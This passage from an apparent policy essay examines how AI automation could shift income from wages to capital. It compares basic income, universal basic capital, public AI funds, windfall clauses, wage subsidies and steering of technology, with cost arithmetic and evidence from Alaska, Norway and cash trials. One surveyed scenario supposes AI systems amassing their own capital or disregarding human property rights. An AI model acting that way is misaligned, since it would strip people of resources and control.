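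| Public wealth fund | Companies, taxpayers or buyers of a natural resource | Managers whom the state appoints | Cash or public services | The fund has less to pay out |
| Windfall clause | Shareholders of the most successful companies | The companies | Whatever the promise provides | Nothing |

Korinek and Lockwood favour shared ownership partly because AI shares should work like insurance, paying most when AI does most damage to wages. If AI disappointed, dividends would be small, but this would matter less because most people would presumably still have jobs. The insurance could fail if AI companies competed so hard that they sold their services at cost. Bookkeepers would still lose their jobs, but shareholders would earn little because the gains would go to customers as lower prices.

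### The price of $1,000 a month

Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States would cost $4.1 trillion a year. That is about 13% of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion, and nearly three quarters of the federal government's expected revenue. As long as most people still have other income, the real burden would be smaller than 13% of GDP, because somebody who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no worse off.

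A fund that earned 4% a year after inflation could pay the same amount without new taxes if it held

$12,000 ÷ 0.04 = $300,000 per person

That comes to about $103 trillion, more than half of everything American households own. American politicians and companies are discussing far smaller funds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a 5% stake in six large AI companies, which Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* values at about $800 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders's share levy would create a fund worth $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

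| Fund | Size | Per person | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 5% stake | $0.8 trillion | $2,300 | $94 |
| Sanders's 50% stake | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |
| Norway's existing fund | $2.2 trillion | $390,000 | $15,700 |
| Fund needed for $1,000 a month | $103 trillion | $300,000 | $12,000 |

Norway could already pay its 5.6 million people a basic income of this size. AI companies would have to become about 15 times as valuable before Sanders's fund could do the same for Americans.

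### What cash payments have done so far

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to found and fund, ran the largest American trial of cash payments. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40 at the start, to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and paid a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payments raised recipients' household incomes by about 40%.

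Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, and their labour force participation rate was 2 percentage points lower. Not counting the payments, they earned about $1,500 a year less. They used most of the extra time for leisure and did not find better jobs. They spent more money, particularly on food, rent and transport. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

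Other trials have found even smaller effects on work. A German trial cited by Growiec and colleagues paid just over a hundred people €1,200 a month for three years, and they worked as many hours as before.

In an economy without wages, it would hardly matter whether cash makes people work less. The American recipients could still get jobs, and for most of them the $1,000 topped up a wage instead of replacing it. They knew the payments would stop after three years. A thousand people were too few to affect rents in two large states, but a payment to everybody might let landlords in a crowded city charge more. Donors supplied the money, so nobody had to pay higher taxes or vote to keep the scheme going.

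Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on overall employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that people spent the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. If machines did that work, the extra spending would not create those jobs.

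The dividend has also been much too small to live on. Norway's fund is larger per person, but the state spends the money on public services instead of sending it to citizens. This large public fortune hasn't made Norwegians stop working, though they still need wages to pay the rent. About 77% of working-age Norwegians have jobs, compared with about 70% in the average OECD country.

### Five futures

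Growiec and colleagues survey proposals for redistribution in September 2026 by asking how each would work in five scenarios:

- AI remains a tool that people have to operate. Inequality rises at first, then falls back towards its earlier level because human work stays scarce.
- AI takes over some essential tasks completely but not others. The result is similar in the end, though inequality may stay high for longer.
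- Transformative AI takes over every essential task. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots.
- AI systems keep their own earnings and accumulate capital alongside people, who own a shrinking part of the economy.
- AI systems disregard human property rights. People then receive only what the AI systems choose to give them, and no redistribution policy matters.

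In the third scenario, only policies that draw on the income from chips, robots and similar equipment are expected to produce lasting reductions in inequality. These policies are universal basic capital and a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income.

How much a basic income rises each year matters a great deal. At $12,000 a person, it would take up 13% of American output today. If output grew by 10% a year and the payment only kept up with prices, it would take up less than 2% after 20 years. People could still buy as much as before, but they would have much less influence over what the economy produced. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. Universal basic capital would avoid this loss of influence because people's dividends grow with the capital they own.

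They also claim that a basic income does not itself change inequality, and that only the way the state funds it matters. This is wrong by their own measure, which compares each income with the average. If two people have $10,000 and $90,000 and each receives $50,000 from an outside source, the gap is still $80,000, but the richer person now has 2.3 times as much as the poorer one instead of nine times. They are right that funding matters, since taxing each person $50,000 would undo the effect.

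They expect AI software's share of income to fall towards zero, because software can run on any suitable hardware and hardware becomes the scarce input. A fund that mainly holds shares in companies that write AI models might then receive little of the income from AI. This assumes that the models compete with one another. A company with the only good model could charge hardware owners a lot to use it.

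### Giving people shares

A weakness of universal basic capital is that poor people may sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of Russian industry. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their universal basic capital.

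In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult coupons that could buy shares in investment funds but could not be exchanged for money. People could move between funds and would receive the dividends, and their shares would return to the state when they died. A plan Garman published in 2025 would require large firms to transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everybody. Garman suggests basing each firm's contribution on its sales in the country, so that it couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters abroad.

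The US tax act of July 2025 created a small scheme of this kind. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it before the year she turns 18. If it grew at 5% a year after inflation, the deposit would be worth about $2,400 by then, and a 4% annual payout would give her $96 a year. She could also sell everything at 18, just as many Russians sold their vouchers.

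Some Republicans would rather give people shares than cash. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and favours "pre-distribution", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means spreading ownership in advance instead of taxing the owners later.

### Public funds, and who wants them

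OpenAI suggested a national Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. According to Corsummit, AI companies would supply part of the initial money, and the fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Sanders pointed out in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that Anthropic has also proposed national funds with stakes in AI.

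OpenAI has its own reasons to make such offers. Salvaggio points out in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (2026) that OpenAI published its paper while facing more competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), OpenAI also uses the paper to call for faster expansion of the electricity grid, which it needs for its data centres.

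By July, OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $70 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $205 to each American. The public would be getting a modest sum in return for its government having a financial interest in raising OpenAI's value.

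The conflict of interest would be larger under Sanders's bill. If a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, the public fund would lose $700 billion, and the payment of just over $1,000 that Sanders expects would shrink by about $100. Every voter would then have a financial reason to oppose the rule. Norway's fund largely avoids this problem by investing only abroad, in companies that the Norwegian government mostly doesn't regulate.

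Sanders wants public ownership partly so that the public can slow AI down. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and use its votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list that Congress provided, and the Senate would confirm them. Independent commissioners could restrain the companies, but the bill would also give a president who controlled the Senate considerable influence over the industry. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) warns that governments can misuse such funds, citing Russia's spending on its war in Ukraine.

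Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it couldn't lose money it had put in. But its fund would own half of the companies, so it would lose as much as all the other shareholders together, and people's payments would fall. AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay out 5% a year. If share prices stayed flat, selling shares would halve the fund's value in about 14 years.

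The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how quickly such holdings can change in value. The government paid $8.9 billion for the shares in August 2025. They were later worth as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The government has announced 43 deals that involve shares or rights to them, but it has no scheme for paying the gains to citizens. CoinGape reports that when TIME asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might".

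Hill and Menke object that the money from Altman's plan would soon run out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while their price rose 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion over ten years, or about $410 a year for each American. They prefer a permanent fund. The Fulcrum describes a version in which the government sells ten-year bonds and invests the proceeds.

This would be a large bet with borrowed money. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5% and its investments earned 10% a year, after ten years it would have $2.59 trillion and owe about $1.55 trillion. But American shares lost about 9% over the ten years to the end of 2009, even with dividends reinvested. A repeat would leave the fund more than $600 billion short, and if disappointing AI growth were the cause, tax revenue might be weak at the same time.

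### Promises from companies

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise to give away part of any profit above a certain fraction of the world's output. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). It is the least demanding option for companies, since it costs them nothing unless their profits become enormous.

Suppose an AI company promised to give away half of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so the company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $1.2 trillion, many times more than any company has ever made. If it made a profit of $3 trillion, it would give away $900 billion, or about $110 for each person on Earth. If it helped only Americans, that would be about $2,600 each. The company and whoever drafted the promise with it would choose the recipients.

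OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of them. The nonprofit may well receive more this way if OpenAI is merely very successful. But it would receive far less if profits were extremely large, which is the case the cap was meant for, and OpenAI removed the cap before that could happen.

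### What the money brings back

Cash payments restore people's influence as consumers. A café earns the same four dollars whether its customer got them from a wage or from the state, so people with a basic income would still affect what firms produce. Their influence might even be more equal than it is now, since everybody would receive the same amount. Payments would also give firms the customers that *The AI Layoff Trap* warns they would lose.

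Transfers and shared ownership would not restore the state's interest in people's prosperity. At a tax rate of 30%, somebody who earns $50,000 a year pays the state $15,000. Somebody who lives on a basic income of $12,000 a year costs the state $8,760, even after a consumption tax takes back 27% of what she spends. The state gains when the worker becomes more productive, but it would save money if the recipient died or emigrated. If a public fund also covered most of the state's spending, the state would come to resemble rentier states funded by oil revenue.

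Transfers also give people nothing to withhold. Workers can strike, but a recipient who refuses a payment only saves the state money. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that even in a very rich society, people should worry about "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power".

Shares can restore a little of this power. If people could choose between competing funds, as in Roemer's scheme, fund managers would have to please them to keep them as investors. The funds could also vote against an AI company's directors. Under Sanders's bill, people could influence the companies only by electing politicians, which they can already do.

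### Budgets, constitutions and legal title

Alaska shows how easily a government can cut a payment that it has to approve every year. The state constitution has protected the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund since 1976, so lawmakers can spend only its earnings. But only an ordinary law, passed in 1982, sets the formula for the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that the dividend needs a yearly budget vote like any other spending.

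Politicians have set the amount ever since. In 2019 Alaskans received $1,600, about $1,400 less than under the formula, according to Alaska Public Media's *Governor signs $1,600 PFD* (2019). The $1,000 they received in 2025 was the lowest dividend on record after inflation, according to the Juneau Empire. Under the formula, the 2026 dividend would have been more than $3,650, the Juneau Independent reports. The House's draft budget included a $1,500 dividend and a one-time increase of nearly $158 million for schools, according to Smith's *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD* (2026). The final deal was $1,000 plus $200 towards energy costs, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*.

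A family of four therefore received almost $10,000 less than under the formula. The money helped to pay for schools and other services that the family might also use. But cutting the dividend also let Alaska continue without a state income tax. A poor family lost as much as a rich one, whereas an income tax would have taken most from people with the highest incomes. Alaska cut the dividend even though nearly every voter receives it, so voters won't necessarily protect a payment that goes to everybody.

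Social Security pensions have been safer than Alaska's dividend because they continue unless Congress changes the law, whereas lawmakers must vote for the dividend. But the legal right to a pension is weaker than many pensioners think. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to their future pensions, however long they have paid in. Under current law, benefits would also fall automatically if the pension fund ran out, and Hill and Menke estimate that cut at 22% in 2032.

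Constitutions are better at protecting a fund's principal or a minimum income than a generous income. Alaska's lawmakers have cut the dividend but left the constitutionally protected principal alone. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2010 that everybody has a right to enough money for a dignified existence, but it let parliament decide the amount. Norway relies mainly on political agreement. In 2001 its politicians decided to spend only the expected return on the country's fund, now estimated at 3% a year. They may spend more in a recession, as they did in 2020, but they have broadly kept to the rule for 25 years without a constitutional limit.

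Legal title should be safest, because a government can't cancel people's property by leaving a line out of the budget, but it can still pressure owners into giving it up. In 2010 about three million Hungarians had private pension accounts in their own names. The government wanted the money to reduce its deficit and debt, and announced that people who kept their accounts would earn no further state pension. All but about 100,000 handed over their savings. These people still worked and paid tax, so the government had more reason to keep them happy than it would in an economy run by machines.

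Owners of ordinary shares can sell them or move them abroad if they expect a seizure. Universal basic capital would have to ban this to stop poor people from selling their stakes, so its owners would lack one of the main protections of other property.

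## Policies to keep human work needed

Governments can more easily take payments and shares away from people whose work nobody needs. Some economists would therefore try to keep human work valuable, instead of only compensating people after it loses value. Korinek's *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* starts from the premise that society should offer a well-paid job to everybody able to work, either because jobs give people meaning or because supporting them in other ways is politically too difficult.

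### Steering technological progress

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that it can be better for a government to push inventors and firms towards technology that raises the demand for labour, accepting slightly lower output in return for higher wages. This is because taxes discourage activity and benefits are expensive to run. If a government could move money from winners to losers at no cost, it should instead let firms use whatever technology produced the most, then share out the proceeds.

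A formula for automation in the Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) version of the paper makes it possible to put numbers on this trade-off:

output = (K ÷ m)^m × (L ÷ (1 − m))^(1−m)

K is the quantity of machines, L the quantity of labour, and m the fraction of tasks that machines do. Workers receive a fraction 1 − m of output. If K is 0.4 and L is 0.6, output is highest when machines do 40% of tasks, and competitive firms would choose that level. For an economy that then produces $100 billion, the formula gives:

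| Tasks done by machines | Output | Workers' income | Output lost per extra dollar for workers, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $100.0 billion | $60.0 billion | – |
| 35% | $99.5 billion | $64.7 billion | 11 cents |
| 30% | $97.9 billion | $68.5 billion | 42 cents |
| 25% | $95.1 billion | $71.4 billion | 96 cents |

Limiting automation slightly sacrifices little because firms gain almost nothing from automating the last few tasks. Most of what workers gain comes from the owners of machines. If taxes and benefits wasted 30 cents for every dollar they delivered to workers, the government should limit automation to about 34% of tasks and use transfers for any further help. If they wasted 60 cents, the limit should be about 30%.

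Choosing which inventions to favour is harder. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) contrast self-driving cars, which may replace drivers, with navigation systems, which let people who don't know a city work as drivers. But navigation systems also hurt taxi drivers who had spent years memorising the streets, so a planner has to consider which workers gain and how well off they already are. The planner also has to consider demand for the product, because if bakers get better tools but people don't want much more bread, bakeries will need fewer bakers.

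Surprisingly, they find that when capital and labour are gross complements, as most estimates suggest, a planner who wants higher wages should favour inventions that make machines more productive over ones that make workers more productive. Better machines increase demand for the people who run them, whereas making workers more productive can mean an employer needs fewer of them.

They also find that firms have a reason to choose technology that makes workers easier to replace, even if it is less efficient. For example, a machine might cost 5% more than the workers it could replace. A firm would still profit from buying it if the threat of using it let the firm cut its other workers' wages by enough. Steering could therefore protect workers' leverage as well as their pay.

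### Why steering eventually stops working

According to Korinek and Stiglitz, the benefit of steering technological progress first rises and then falls as technology lowers the value of labour. Past a certain point, they argue, the government should rely more on redistribution.

A rough example shows how this can happen. Suppose the state pays everybody $10,000 a year, steering raises wages by 10%, and an extra dollar is worth four times as much to somebody with half the income. A worker on $50,000 gains $5,000. If AI lowers her wage to $10,000, she gains $1,000, but because she is poorer, it is worth 1.8 times as much to her as the $5,000 was. At a wage of $1,000 she gains $100, which is worth 0.6 times as much to her as the $5,000 was. Raising the state payment by 10% would bring her $1,000 at any wage.

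Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that as labour loses its economic value, efforts to steer technology should aim more at people's well-being and less at their productivity. That might mean developing medicines, or equipment that makes the remaining jobs more pleasant.

Unlike the planner in these models, real governments don't know what each invention will do to wages. The effect of general-purpose AI is especially hard to predict, because the same model can help a junior lawyer check contracts or let her firm manage without her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment declined where users handed Claude whole tasks, but not where they worked on tasks with it. Governments may therefore have more success influencing how firms use AI than which models companies build.

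### Taxes and research money

In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek proposes lower taxes on labour and possibly targeted taxes on technology that only replaces workers. Taxing labour and technology equally would remove an artificial reason to automate, so it makes sense even to people who don't expect AI to cause mass unemployment.

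The American tax law of July 2025 gives tax breaks for both human work and machines. Through 2028, a single person can deduct up to $12,500 a year of extra pay for overtime, which saves somebody in the 22% tax bracket up to $2,750. But overtime goes to people who already have jobs, so the deduction does little for anybody trying to find one. The law also made the immediate deduction for equipment permanent, which left machines taxed less than work.

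Korinek also says governments should judge research proposals partly by their likely effect on workers. He suggests funding, for example, systems that guide less-skilled workers through complex assembly or give doctors a second opinion on a diagnosis. He wants workers' representatives to have a say in which technology their employers adopt, because they often know where a tool would help.

Money for such work is scarce. In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme, but labour is only one of its five areas. Its whole budget would cover a small part of the cost of one large data centre. Public money could achieve more in fields such as schools and hospitals, where the state is the main customer and can decide what to buy as well as what to fund.

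### Paying for work

A wage subsidy covers part of the gap between what a worker needs and what employers will pay. In 2025, the Earned Income Tax Credit in the United States gave a family with three children 45 cents for each dollar it earned, up to a maximum credit of $8,046. The credit shrank at higher incomes. A worker without children could get at most $649. People with no earnings got nothing, so the credit does little for someone who can't find a job.

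*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a subsidy for workers AI replaces, funded by a tax on workers it makes more productive. If AI raises one worker's pay from $80,000 to $120,000 and cuts another's from $60,000 to $40,000, a transfer of $25,000 leaves them with $95,000 and $65,000, so both are better off than before. The model assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax. It also divides all of GDP between the two kinds of worker, so it doesn't cover cases where the gains go to owners of capital.

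A subsidy that keeps people employed has to grow as machines get cheaper. If a worker needs $50,000 a year and a machine can do her job for $30,000, a $20,000 subsidy is enough to keep her employed. If the machine's cost falls to $1,000 a year, the state has to pay $49,000. The subsidy is then almost a basic income, but she has to go to work to receive it.

A job guarantee makes the government responsible for finding people work. In December 2025 India's parliament passed a law promising 125 days of paid work a year to every rural household whose adults volunteer for unskilled manual labour, up from 100 days under the previous scheme. Indian states must suspend the work for up to 60 days a year around sowing and harvest, so that farmers can find labourers. Britain announced a smaller guarantee in November 2025, for people aged 18 to 21 who have been on benefits and looking for work for 18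 months. It offers six months' work, and the government pays employers the full cost of 25 hours a week at the minimum wage.

Guaranteed work, as in the Indian scheme, can strengthen labourers' bargaining position because they can turn down a farmer who offers too little. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar reported in 2023 that when Andhra Pradesh improved how it ran the older scheme, poor households' earnings rose by about 14%, mostly through work outside the scheme. This bargaining power depends on farmers needing labourers. If machines brought in the harvest, a guaranteed job would still provide an income, but farmers would not have to match its pay.

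### Reserving work for people

A government can also forbid machines to do certain jobs. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks. The law's aim was to protect patients, so it would be harder to defend if AI therapy proved safer than human therapy.

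Unions can win similar rules by contract. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts signed a six-year agreement in 2025 that raises pay by about 62% and bans fully automated terminals and equipment. They had shut the ports for three days the previous October. The ban protects their bargaining power until 2030, but they won it because that power was already strong.

### Should people have to work for their income?

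If machines could do nearly everything, a government might still want to make support conditional on work. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) points out that the choice between a basic income and a job guarantee depends on whether work gives people meaning they can't get elsewhere. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, set a stricter condition. They argue that the state should encourage work only if it has benefits that people don't fully consider when deciding whether to work, since people who enjoy work can choose it without being forced. For example, work might create social ties or political stability that benefit others, or people might underestimate how much the routine helps them.

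Suppose a woman's work no longer adds anything to output. The time she would gain by quitting is worth $8,000 a year to her, and the company and routine of her job are worth $6,000, so she would rather quit. But if her presence is worth $3,000 a year to her colleagues, she and they are better off overall if she stays. The state could get her to stay by paying her a $3,000 annual bonus for working, and it would have no reason to take away her whole income if she refused.

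In an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh, Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some Rohingya refugees a simple job and others the same amount of money for nothing. Those with jobs ended up with considerably better mental health, and 66% of them were willing to go on working for a while without pay. This is good evidence that work can be valuable apart from the wage. It is also some evidence against compelling people to work on the grounds that they undervalue it, since most of these workers valued the job enough to do it for free. The benefit could be smaller elsewhere, though, because these refugees are legally barred from most jobs and have few other ways to fill their days.

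Korinek and Juelfs expect that society could eventually provide the benefits of work in other ways. Many retired people already get company and routine from clubs, volunteering or looking after grandchildren. According to Korinek and Lockwood's summary of the result, welfare is highest when people's payments don't depend on whether they work, as long as people take all the benefits of work into account.

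### Work that nobody needs

The main objection to keeping people in work that machines could do is that much of their pay becomes a hidden transfer. If a shop has to employ a cashier for $40,000 a year when a machine would cost $5,000, its customers or owners pay an extra $35,000 a year to support her. A tax could raise the same $35,000 and give it to her without taking up 40 hours of her week.

Such work also gives people little leverage. If a machine can immediately replace a striking cashier, her strike saves her employer money. A law that forbids the shop to open without her would make her strike effective again, but only while the government kept the law.

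American railway firemen tended the boilers on steam engines, and diesel engines have no boiler. But the firemen's unions could still stop the trains, and in 1937 they won an agreement that kept firemen on most diesels. In 1963, facing a national strike, Congress imposed arbitration, and the arbitrators let railways phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines. The unions had preserved jobs of doubtful use for 26 years, long enough for many firemen to retire, but they couldn't protect those jobs once the state turned against them.

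Competition puts further pressure on anyone who keeps unneeded workers. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that is 20% faster and 10% better than a company's junior employees and costs $10,000 a year for each employee it replaces. A company that kept its junior staff out of loyalty would lose business to one that replaced them. Drago and Laine still want AI developers to build tools that extend what people can do, because they don't trust institutions alone to protect people who have no economic power. But such tools keep people needed only while a person with AI does better than AI alone, and in Drago and Laine's own scenario people eventually slow the AI system down and make its results worse.

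Rules that bind all competitors reduce the pressure to automate. Ports can't easily move, so dockworkers are easier to protect than factory workers whose products compete with imports. Illinois can stop every therapist in the state from handing patients over to AI, but stopping residents from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot will be harder.

Countries also compete with one another, so a policy's effect on growth matters. The cost of keeping a fixed number of people in unneeded work matters less as the economy grows, as does the cost of a guaranteed payment to citizens. But a rule that lowered annual growth from 5% to 4% would leave the country 25% poorer after 30 years than it would otherwise have been.

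### Buying time

Korinek argues that steering can "buy time" to build institutions for an economy that needs little labour, but he doesn't expect it to work forever. Korinek and Lockwood also list steering among the preparations for such an economy.

Spreading automation over more years helps because people leave occupations anyway. If 4% of bookkeepers retire or change jobs each year and nobody replaces them, 18% will have left after five years and 56% after twenty. Automation spread over twenty years could therefore remove more than half of these jobs without any dismissals. A public fund also needs time to grow. A state that saved 1% of today's GDP every year and earned 5% a year on it would have about 5.5% of today's GDP after five years and 33% after twenty.

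If a technology would raise output by 20%, postponing it for five years loses the equivalent of a full year's output, some of which might have been better medicine. Governments could also waste the time gained by the delay. Protected workers may see no need to retrain, and politicians may see no need to change the tax system while wages still bring in revenue.

The best reason to accept some delay in automation is that people can bargain for lasting rights while their work is still needed. Dockworkers who can close a port could ask for shares in the automated terminal as well as a ban on it, and voters could demand a public fund while the state still depends on their taxes. The delay would help much less if they made these demands only after wages had collapsed.
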